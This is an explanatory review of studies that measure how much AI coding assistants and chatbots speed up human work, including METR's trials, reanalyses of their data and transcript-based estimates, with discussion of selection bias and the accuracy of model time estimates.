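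The results also don't cover later models. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, and METR wrote that more reliable models could speed up the same developers on the same projects. After a follow-up study with newer tools, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026.

The effect of the developers' inexperience is harder to assess. All of them had used AI tools before, but fewer than half had used Cursor. If they were still learning, the slowdown should have shrunk over time, but excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI hardly changed it. The developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. The only developer known at publication to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer, who was slower with AI, later reported more than 100 hours of experience before the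 study. Counting both brings the estimated effect for experienced users to about zero, but two people are too few to show much about what long practice could achieve.

The small number of developers also limits how precisely the trial could measure the average. Tasks by the same developer tend to resemble each other, so 246 tasks from 16 people carry less information than 246 tasks from 246 people would. The researchers tried several methods that allow for this. Most gave similar intervals, and one gave a somewhat wider one. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so one or two unusual people did not produce the result.

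### A reanalysis of the data

METR published the time for each task, so others could check the calculation. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% exactly and then calculated the effect in other ways:

| What the calculation compares | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical times (geometric means) | 19% (−0.2% to 42%) | 23% (1% to 50%) |
| Total hours (ordinary means) | 24% (0.4% to 53%) | 34% (9% to 64%) |

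METR's equation uses logarithms, so it compares geometric means. Managers usually want to know how many more hours the work took in total, which requires comparing arithmetic means.

The ordinary and geometric means would give the same slowdown if AI had lengthened every task by the same percentage, but times with AI were also more spread out. On the log scale, their standard deviation after adjustment was 0.66, compared with 0.60 without AI. A few very long tasks raise the ordinary mean more than the geometric mean. Lijo calculates that, if the times follow a bell curve on the log scale, this difference in spread alone would make a 19% slowdown in the geometric mean about 23% in the ordinary mean.

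The intervals in the table come from a stricter method than METR's. Lijo left out one developer at a time to see how much the result moved, and allowed for the small number of developers. The interval for METR's own measure then just includes zero, while the one for total hours just excludes it. Neither result deserves much weight, because the lower end of METR's interval moved by less than two percentage points from its original 1.6%. The trial was too small to settle whether the true slowdown was trivial or large. Lijo calculates that it could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks. Even with the stricter method, the lower end of the interval is far from the 20% saving that developers reported, so the gap between belief and measurement remains.

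Lijo also asked on what share of the tasks AI had helped. The data allow any answer from 3% to 82%. So wide a range can fit one average because the trial timed each task only once. Suppose that a trial was large enough to reveal exactly how long tasks take under each condition, and that the times, in minutes, were 60, 80, 100 and 120 without AI and 70, 90, 110 and 158 with it. The average rises from 90 to 107 minutes, or 19%. But the trial can't show which time with AI belongs to which task:

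| Task | Without AI | With AI, if it helps on none | With AI, if it helps on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 158 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| C | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| D | 120 | 158 | 110 |

In one case AI slows all four tasks by varying amounts, and in the other it speeds up three and greatly slows the fourth. Both cases produce the same two lists of times, so analyzing the lists cannot show which one occurred.

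The lists still limit the share of tasks on which AI could have helped. Lijo divided each task's time by its forecast to allow for difficulty, then compared the two groups using Makarov bounds, which put that share between 3% and 82%. The upper limit is 82% because, at some multiple of the forecast, the share of tasks finished was about 18 percentage points higher without AI than with it. At least 18% of tasks would therefore have been finished by that point without AI but not with it, so AI cannot have helped on them. The lower limit comes from the reverse comparison, at a point where slightly more of the tasks with AI had been finished.

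The extremes are possible, but pairings like those in the last column of the table are less likely, because a task that is unexpectedly hard without AI is often hard with it too.

### A second test of people's judgment

If the developers' main mistake was to underestimate how long their work would take with AI, other people might make it too. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on much simpler work in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. They wrote 24 tasks that people can do in under five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medalists, with an easier and a harder version of each type.

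Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. Others did four tasks each and were randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot. The researchers used separate groups because people who had just thought about or done a task would then do it faster.

| | Predicted (seconds) | Measured (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
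| Time saved | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted their time without AI almost correctly, but working with AI took twice as long as they expected. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds, or 8%, was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI raised the average time from 60 to 70 seconds.

Most of the time went into using the chatbot. Participants took 49 seconds to write a prompt and 38 to deal with the answer, even though 41% of the prompts were copies of the instructions. People seem to imagine the answer arriving quickly and forget that they have to ask for it and read it. They expected to save only about 11 seconds when Yu and colleagues asked about help from another participant instead of AI, so they don't make the same mistake about every kind of help.

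These tasks differ greatly from those in METR's trial. Typing a prompt takes up much of a one-minute task and very little of a two-hour one, so we can't draw any conclusions about programming from the size of the saving. The participants assigned to AI also had to use it, whereas METR's developers could choose not to. The errors in both studies had the same direction and the same source, although the two groups had little else in common.

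Yu and colleagues also tested whether experience corrects the error. People did two tasks, either with AI or alone, and then chose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks would be faster without it. Two short tasks give people little experience, but METR's developers worked on real tasks for weeks, and their average estimate of the time AI saved only fell from 24% to 20%.

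## Trials that found savings, and METR's second study

The experts who expected AI to save METR's developers more than a third of their time had some basis for their forecast. By 2025, several experiments had found that people worked faster or got more done with AI. These experiments mostly tested simpler tools on simpler work than METR's study did, and not all of them measured time.

### What the earlier experiments measured

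Peng and colleagues (2023) had programmers write a small web server in JavaScript. Those randomly given access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, finished in 56% less time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the programmers came from the freelancing site Upwork and that the 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%, which is equivalent to a speedup factor of 1.3 to 9. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time.

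Cui and colleagues (2025) counted output instead. In trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, measured as pull requests, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond counted how many issues customer support workers resolved per hour. Their study was not a randomized trial. The company introduced an AI tool gradually, and they compared workers who already had it with those who didn't yet. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) puts the average gain at 14% to 15%, and the gain for novices at 34%.

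More output per week and less time per task are different quantities, and the percentages don't match even when they describe the same change. If people work the same hours on the same kind of task, 26% more output means 21% less time for each task:

| Work | What the researchers measured | Result with AI | Implied time saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programming task | Time to finish | 56% less | 56% |
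| Professional writing | Time to finish | 40% less | 40% |
| Software development | Tasks completed | 26% more | 21% |
| Customer support | Issues resolved per hour | 14% more | 12% |

Researchers sometimes confuse a reduction in time with an increase in productivity. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) calls the Copilot result a 55.8% increase in productivity, but a programmer who needs 55.8% less time can do 126% more work in an hour.

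The last column is also only as reliable as its assumption. Developers can submit more pull requests by working longer or splitting their work into smaller pieces, and a support worker who handles two chats at once can resolve more issues per hour without shortening either chat. Extra pull requests also may not become finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. The study wasn't a randomized trial, but it followed the work through to release. After companies adopted AI agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the number of finished issues did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

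Studies of AI coding assistants use such varied measures that an average across them would mean little. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in this research. A typical study used about five of them.

Less experienced people gained more in the Copilot experiment, the three company trials and the customer support study. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed down highly experienced developers who had worked on their own projects for years.

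### Newer models in a chat window

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so their results may be out of date. Merali (2025) tested how much the model matters in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigning more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. At that rate, a model two years newer would cut it by about 15%.

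Merali's headline figure is much larger. Participants earned base pay of $15 for each acceptable task, and those with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute. If everyone had sped up equally, that would be a time saving of 45%. But averaging earnings per minute gives the fastest people a lot of weight. Suppose two people take 20 minutes each without AI, and 5 and 35 minutes with it. The average time is still 20 minutes, yet average pay rises from $0.75 to $1.71 a minute. Something similar may have happened here, because the average task took about 26 minutes across all participants and about 25 minutes in the group without AI. These rounded averages may not cover exactly the same submissions, but they seem inconsistent with a 45% cut in total working time.

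Participants had only a chat window with limited access to other tools. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain in base pay per minute was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### METR's second study

METR started its second study in August 2025, as more developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained why they didn't trust the result.

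Ten of the 16 original developers came back, and METR recruited 47 more. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (stores of a project's code). METR again randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
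| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer results are consistent with AI making no difference. The second row is missing six of the original developers, and the tasks had changed too, so the first two rows don't show the same people going from a slowdown to a speedup.

The new recruits' estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. This is a little surprising, because the recruits' projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, where METR had thought AI might help more. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. It could also be due to which developers and tasks were missing from the data.

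### Which way the biases push

More developers now told METR they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they chose. One of the original developers was torn about coming back and explained, "I really like using AI!"

If AI helps the developers who stayed away more than those who took part, the measured saving is too small. But METR knows only that the absent developers *expect* a lot from AI, and in its first trial such expectations were far too high, though still somewhat informative. So this bias probably makes the saving look too small, but nobody can tell from the developers' enthusiasm by how much.

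Developers who took part also chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out even a few tasks like that can greatly lower the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 100 minutes without AI and 95 with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. A trial of the nine ordinary tasks would find a saving of 5%. Adding the tenth would raise the saving to 24% on METR's logarithmic measure, and to 54% of total hours. However, the developer might never have done the tenth task by hand, in which case counting all 18 hours as saved would overstate what AI contributed.

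METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and thinks this probably increased the selection effect. Someone who hates working without AI might put up with it for $150 but not for $50, so the pay cut would also make the saving look too small. It also makes the two studies harder to compare, because the pay changed along with the tools.

Developers may also have recorded their time inaccurately, which could make the saving look too small or too large. They often worked on something else while an agent ran. If they counted the whole wait, their recorded time with AI was too long and the saving looked too small. If two agents ran side by side for an hour and the developer recorded an hour for each task, the same hour was counted twice. But a developer who recorded only the minutes spent writing prompts, and forgot the time it took to get back into the task, would make the saving look too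 large.

METR considered several other problems less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the ones that turned out to be hardest, the recorded times without AI are too short, and the estimated saving is again too small. The developers' forecasts can correct for this only where they expected the difficulty.

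Two of the lesser problems could make the time savings from AI look larger than they are. Some developers said that agents had shifted their work towards tasks that suit AI, where the savings would be larger than on the work they used to do. Others said that the quality of their finished work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. If they wrote fewer tests with AI, some of the time saved came from doing less work, but if they wrote more, the true saving is larger than it looks.

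METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers, although the selection bias is limited because it seems to affect only a minority of people and tasks. That seems right about selection, but the estimate could still be too high by chance, or because developers recorded too little time with AI.

### How the effect varied

METR's argument works only if AI helps more on the kinds of task that developers held back. The developers' forecasts, which METR published with the data, allow a partial check of this. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that tasks took 6% less time with AI overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks.

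This is weak support for METR's explanation. TFD tried different cutoffs, picked one that tended to give a large difference, and reports no confidence intervals. A cutoff in minutes saved also selects long tasks, since nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute task, so the gap may reflect task length as much as how well AI suits the work.

TFD also estimated an effect for each developer, using a model that pulls extreme results towards the average. The largest saving was 25%.

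To get a sense of how much selection might matter, TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing. It assumed that the saving on missing tasks was 7 percentage points higher, the difference between 12% and 5%. The developers who took part would then save 6% on the included tasks and 13% on the missing ones, an average of 9.5%. TFD also assumed that every missing developer saved as much as the best one in the sample, which gives 25% and 32%, an average of 28.5%. The average of the two groups is 19% with these rounded figures, and TFD reports 20%.

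TFD doesn't present this as a best guess, and it shouldn't be used as one, because the true figure could be above or below 20%. The calculation may overstate the saving because it assumes that half the tasks were held back, when 30% to 50% of developers held back some of their tasks. It also gives every missing developer the largest effect in the sample. But it may understate the saving too, because a task that goes from 20 hours to 2 has a saving of 90%, far more than any saving used in the calculation.

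### Randomized trials published in 2026

Recently published trials may have tested older tools. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized trial of an AI agent with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, but the trial took place in August 2024.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 trial of Figma Make, a newer tool that creates and edits designs from written requests. The researchers work for Figma, the design software company that makes the tool. An outside firm recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers and ran the sessions. Half of each group could use Figma Make, and the others edited by hand without any of Figma's AI features.

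Everyone had to make the same three changes to a social media app: convert it to dark mode, add an item to a menu, and build a comment panel that opens with a click. A moderator stopped the clock only after checking that the design matched a reference image, so the recorded time included fixing any AI mistakes. The table shows the time saved in minutes and seconds, with an asterisk marking statistically significant differences.

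| Task | Everyone | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | 0:56 | −1:21 | 3:13 |
| Menu item | 2:52* | 1:10 | 4:34* |
| Comment panel | 11:21* | 7:41* | 15:00* |
| All three | 15:08* | 7:30* | 22:46* |

Figma Make saved 27% of the total time, or about 20% if each task counts equally. Product managers, who use Figma less, saved 35%. Designers saved 17%, but that result is barely statistically significant, and in another version of the analysis they saved only three minutes, which could be due to chance.

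These times cover only the people who finished, which probably makes the saving look too small. Only 56% of product managers completed the comment panel, and having Figma Make raised their chance of completing it by 38 percentage points. Those who finished without it were probably the more skilled ones, so the comparison is between a select group working without AI and a broader group working with it. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the selection happens afterwards.

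The tasks were also unusually well defined. In ordinary design work, designers don't start with a picture of the finished result, and colleagues change their minds along the way. Stewart and colleagues say the savings may not carry over to such work. A timed session also leaves out any time lost later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding, and a programmer who doesn't understand the code may take longer to change it.

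### Experiments that don't take AI away

METR considered several ways to avoid the selection problems. More people might agree to work without AI if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part, and the results would be less precise. METR could also give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did. Its other options were surveys, tests of agents working alone, and data from ordinary work, including transcripts of coding sessions.

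METR researcher Kwa (2026) cites developers' preference for AI as a sign of how much it helps, and writes that the speedup was large enough to rule out a randomized trial. Developers' preference is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most developers in the early-2025 trial kept using the AI code editor afterwards even though AI had slowed them down on average.

By November 2026, METR had piloted a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active human time.

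With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speedup factor of 1.8. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and everyone had AI, so nobody had to skip the study to avoid working without it. But the factor compares one model with another, on a single task. Fable 5's speedup over working unaided would be 1.8 if Opus 4.6 saved no time, and 3.6 if Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed.

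## Estimates from METR's own coding transcripts

METR also considered using transcripts of ordinary work, which can be collected without asking anyone to give up AI. In February 2026, METR researcher Amy Deng published *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*. The study used 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced with Claude Code in January, leaving out those with confidential information.

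### From transcript to speedup factor

Deng calculated a speedup factor separately for each person and day, estimating both times as Anthropic had done:

1. One model, GPT-4o, shortened the transcripts by summarizing what the agent did between the user's messages. Code changes stayed in full.
2. A second model, GPT-5, read the shortened transcript and decided which requests had succeeded. It then estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full context would need to produce the successful output.
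3. Deng counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. A window with messages to several agents counted only once.
4. The speedup factor was the total from step 2 divided by the total from step 3.

Step 3 improves on Anthropic's study because it uses the times at which people typed. The windows are still crude, though. They count ten minutes of work for someone who types one line and goes to lunch, and they may miss most of the half hour that someone spends reading the agent's code before replying.

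The estimates also leave out work done outside Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, has the same limitation, because session records omit the time users spend coding before or after a session and the time colleagues spend reviewing the code.

Deng checked whether software had produced any of 100 supposedly human messages from the most advanced user, and found no obvious mistakes. But the study doesn't compare the windows with independently recorded working time. As in Anthropic's study, only the estimates of time without AI were properly checked.

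### What the judge left out

Agents do a lot of work that a person working alone would never need to do. If the judge counted all of it, an agent could raise the speedup factor by making mistakes and fixing them. Deng therefore told the judge to estimate only the time needed for the net successful output:

| What the judge left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| Failed tasks | The user didn't accept the output |
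| Work abandoned when the user changed plans | It wasn't part of the final result |
| Setting up and managing agents | Without agents, nobody would need to |
| Explanations of code written in the same session | Someone who had written the code would already understand it |
| Fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced | An experienced engineer wouldn't have made them |
| Writing out long design documents | Only the time needed to arrive at the design counted |

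The time people spent on failed tasks still counted as time with AI if they were typing messages. If somebody spends an hour on a feature that would have taken four hours by hand, then wastes another hour on one that never works, the speedup factor is 2, not 4. Counting the wasted time is better than Anthropic's correction for failed tasks, which ignored it.

This approach works only if the judge can detect failures. Its instructions were to treat a request as successful if the user moved on to a new topic without complaint. Deng found that the judge also tended to rate work as successful when users quit without saying anything was wrong, as many people do when they give up. The judge read each transcript separately, so it couldn't detect when a later session undid the work or started it again. If somebody silently gives up on a feature and gets it right in a second session, the judge may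 count the feature twice.

Users often discard code that an agent has written. *SWE-chat* found that only 59.4% of agents' code survived into users' commits. The agents had rewritten some of the rest themselves. An instruction to count only net output should exclude much of that rewritten code, but it can't exclude code that a user deletes the next day.

### Speedups from 1.5 to 13

The estimated speedup factors for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6. Allowing for day-to-day variation widens the range to about 1.5 to 13, or time savings of about 33% to 92%.

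| Person | Speedup factor | Hours a day with Claude Code | Days active | Average number of agents running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 26 | 2.74 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 19 | 1.57 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 18 | 1.48 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 11 | 1.25 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 20 | 1.29 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 20 | 1.38 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 11 | 1.07 |

Person A is unusual enough that an average over all seven people would be misleading. Person A accounts for about half of the group's total hours with Claude Code. Multiplying A's daily hours by the speedup factor gives about 130 hours of unassisted work per active day, or more than three ordinary working weeks. A few extreme sessions don't seem to explain this, because the mean and median speedup factors for A's individual transcripts were fairly close.

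Deng calls each factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made that person, and believes the true gain is substantially lower. Most of the known errors make the factors too high. The bound is soft because some errors could make them too low, and because the study covers only Claude Code. For example, somebody who spends four hours coding with a speedup factor of 4, two hours on other work in a chat window with a factor of 10, and two hours in meetings would have a factor of 4.75 for the whole day, higher than for coding alone. Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

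### Several agents at once

Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and switched between projects while agents worked. Person A wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, so that some agents could run for one to three hours or more without help.

Running several agents at once can raise the speedup factor. If a person spends an hour directing two agents, and each completes a task that would take three hours by hand, the factor is 6, compared with 3 for one agent and the same hour of attention. Long unattended runs can also raise the factor, even with a single agent, because one message that starts a three-hour run may count as only ten minutes of human time.

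The most extreme transcript had a speedup factor of 196. Person A typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, and the judge estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes without AI. The speedup factor therefore implies about four minutes of A's time. For individual transcripts, Deng split each time window among the sessions in use, so a transcript can be assigned less than ten minutes of a person's time. Four minutes may be enough to request such an evaluation, but it is hardly enough to read the result.

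People who ran more agents had higher speedup factors, but the number of agents doesn't explain the whole difference. A's factor is 5.5 times G's. Dividing each person's factor by their average number of agents reduces the gap to about twofold. This calculation is rough because people who run many agents may also choose tasks that suit long unattended runs. Deng doesn't claim that parallel work caused the higher factors, and notes that the extra tasks might be less valuable.

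Still, someone who directs three agents for an hour has spent only one hour, and counting each window once avoids the double counting that was possible in METR's second study. Deng also points out that METR's first trial had developers work on one task at a time, which may have understated how much AI could help people who work on several tasks at once.

### A check against people's estimates

To test the judge, Deng collected 34 estimates from METR staff of how long the work would have taken without AI. Four people estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts. One person estimated the other eight from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a few larger misses. The log correlation was 0.83.

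Deng notes that this is higher than the correlations in Anthropic's ticket test, even the developers' own. The comparison is too favorable to the judge, because its estimates were compared with other estimates, while the tickets had recorded working times. If a person and a model both think a job would take a day, they agree perfectly even if it would really take three. The judge also saw the finished code, while the people and models in the ticket test had only a description. The correlation is also imprecise because it comes from only 34 pairs. Even if they were all independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.68 to 0.91.

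The larger problem is that the judge gave longer times than people did in most of the 34 cases. If its estimates were twice as long as they should be, A's speedup factor would fall to 5.8 and G's to about 1, which means no time saved. Deng concludes that the method can help distinguish factors of 1, 10 and 100. That seems fair, but several of the seven people have factors between 2 and 4, where an error of two to three times matters a lot.

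For a few days, Deng also asked several staff members how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All their answers were below the factor calculated from the judge's estimates, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. The developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. If the staff did the same, the judge's factors exceed the true speedup by even more than they exceed the staff's answers.

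But METR's staff may be unusually cautious. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, they reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. They know about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

Deng also compared the estimates for one person with the number of lines of code that person committed each day. Lines of code accounted for about 46% of the variation in estimated minutes, and adding the number of issues explained little more. This suggests the estimates reflect something real, but the comparison can't show whether they are too long.

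The estimates also depend on which model makes them. Epoch AI adapted Deng's method for its study of the Codex project, using three models from different companies to estimate the work in each pull request. The models agreed closely on which pull requests took longer, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Longer reasoning changed the median estimate by only about 10% in a test on 20 pull requests, and giving the models file-reading tools and the full code changes made no further difference at the median. Epoch AI's models read code changes instead of transcripts, so their spread may not apply to Deng's study. But Deng used only one model, and a different one might have raised or lowered all seven factors together.

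### Work that nobody would have done

Even a perfect estimate of how long work would take without AI can exaggerate the benefit, because people use AI for some tasks they would not otherwise have done (task substitution). The person who reviewed eight pieces of work for Deng would not have done 3.5 of them without AI, and those 3.5 made up about 47% of the total estimated time without AI.

Suppose this person had a speedup factor of 4, so that an hour with AI produced what would have taken four hours by hand. About 1.9 of those four hours would be for tasks the person would never have done by hand. If those tasks were worthless, the hour with AI replaced only 2.1 hours of useful work. They were probably worth something, so the gain in value is a factor between 2.1 and 4, assuming the other estimates are right.

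Eight pieces of work by one person are a very small sample, but larger surveys also suggest that task substitution is common. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, and they estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Some of that work sounds dispensable, such as nice-to-have interactive dashboards, but some might be quite valuable, such as documentation and tests that nobody had previously found time for.

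The respondents to METR's survey reported a median speedup factor of 3, but their median estimates of the gain in value were only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked the question. METR had expected this gap because of task substitution. These estimates are still impressions, and some respondents were probably too optimistic. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

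A large amount of agent activity may also lead to little extra code. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), they made only about 10% more commits. The rest of the activity may still have been useful. In a separate company survey, technical staff reported using agents for something other than writing code, such as analysis, research or planning, in 89% of their evaluations of these tools. Commit counts don't measure the value of such work, and a model judge can estimate how long it would take but not whether anybody needed it.

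METR's later pilot with a single fixed task avoids this problem.

### Choice of tasks and specialization

Transcripts contain only the tasks that people brought to AI, which is the opposite of the selection problem in METR's second study. Someone who gets a speedup factor of 4 on those tasks might get a much smaller speedup on other tasks, or even lose time.

Anthropic interviewed 53 of its staff and found that they tended to give Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring. They tended to do high-level design themselves, and to make the decisions that depended on knowing the organization. One person usually didn't use Claude for tasks of less than ten minutes, and another sometimes found it quicker to do a job than to explain the context to Claude. If METR's staff choose tasks in a similar way, their transcripts are a poor guide to the rest of their work.

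The judge's prompt also describes a different person from the one who did the work. Deng asked how long an experienced engineer with full context would take, but people at METR mostly do tasks they specialize in. Suppose such an engineer would need three hours for a task that the specialist could do in two. If the specialist does it in one hour with AI, the true speedup factor is 2, but the judge's estimate gives 3.

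Deng thinks this is one reason the judge's estimates were longer than the staff's. The study did not measure it separately, and the unrecognized failures described above could produce the same pattern.

Specialization can also bias the estimate in the other direction. A backend engineer at Anthropic used Claude to build a complex user interface and said they couldn't have done it alone, at least not on time. An experienced interface designer would have needed much less time, so a judge's estimate based on an expert's time would understate the engineer's speedup. But people rarely take on such work without AI, so the larger speedup based on the engineer's own time would mostly reflect task substitution.

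### Half of which day?

Most people don't spend all day coding, so a speedup factor for coding has to be combined with the rest of their work. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. The factor is 4 for the coding and 1 for the meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings still four:

(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5

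Now suppose instead that coding took up half of the researcher's day *before* AI. The old day had four hours of coding and four of meetings. With AI, the coding takes one hour and the meetings still take four:

8 ÷ (4 ÷ 4 + 4) = 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6

Both calculations are correct, but they apply to different workdays. In the first, coding takes half of the researcher's hours with AI and would take 80% of the hours if the researcher did the same work without it. In the second, coding took half of the hours before AI and now takes a fifth of the hours the same work requires.

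The gap becomes very large when AI is much faster:

| Speedup factor on half the day | Overall, if the half is in hours worked with AI | Overall, if the half is in the old hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 1.85 |

The last column, unlike the middle one, can never go above 2, because the meetings still take half of the old day however fast the coding becomes. A factor of 12 for coding, close to person A's, would give an overall factor of 6.5 in the middle column and less than 2 in the last.

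Deng measured hours worked with AI, so the first calculation is the right way to combine a speedup factor from transcripts with the rest of the researcher's work. But its 20 hours include any coding that the researcher would never have done by hand. The second calculation avoids this problem by starting from the work done before AI, but it assumes that AI would speed up all of that coding by a factor of 4, including tasks that people now choose to do without it. If that assumption and the others in Cunningham and Whitfill's proof hold, the gain in value is a factor of between 1.6 and 2.5.

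People often report the share of their work that involves AI without making clear which hours they mean. For example, Anthropic's staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work. If Claude sped up that work by a factor of 4, the overall speedup would be 2.8 if they meant their current hours, and 1.8 if they meant the hours the work used to take.

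## How well models predict the time a task takes people

Researchers can test a model's estimates of how long tasks take without AI by comparing them with recorded times for tasks that people have already done. Claude's estimates for software tickets were too long more often than too short, and METR's transcript judge usually gave longer times than people did. Two newer models have made similar errors.

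### Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on two benchmarks

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for tasks from two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing models). Each prompt contained the task description, some background, and reference points covering the expected range of difficulty. For software tasks, the prompt specified an engineer who is moderately familiar with the code, writes proper tests and works without AI. The models had to justify each estimate and divide it into time for investigation, implementation and testing.

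The software tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Human annotators had sorted them into four time categories, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Both models' estimates fell in such a narrow range that they barely separated the longer categories.

As in the ticket test, some compression is reasonable when models see only a description. The categories are also annotators' judgments, since nobody timed the work.

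The other benchmark, Cybench, does have recorded times. Its tasks are puzzles from four hacking competitions, in which teams had to find a hidden piece of text by, for example, breaking a cipher. For each puzzle, it gives the time the first team took to solve it, from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 put the puzzles in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

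The comparison probably exaggerates this error. The models had to predict an expert's time, while a first-solve time is the fastest among all the teams that tried. If a typical expert needs twice as long as the fastest team, a perfect estimate will look twice as long as it should be.

### Whether examples and project history help

The reference points in the prompts didn't prevent either error. Examples from the same project might help more. *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on story points, which many software teams use to estimate effort. Story points have no fixed unit, and each project has its own scale. Developers in one project gave 3 points to a faulty link and 13 to a new way of laying out a planning board.

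Four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano, estimated story points for items from 16 projects. Without any examples, they did better than a machine learning model trained on 80% of the data. Five examples from the project improved the results further. The examples could also be comparisons, where a developer says only which of two items takes more effort. People find this easier than estimating points, but the models were no better at comparing items than at estimating points.

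By contrast, ten examples had hardly improved Claude's correlations on software tickets, so the benefit isn't consistent. Shetty and colleagues also measured only correlations, not the size of the errors. And story points are estimates that developers make before doing the work, so a model with a perfect score would only reproduce those estimates, including any errors.

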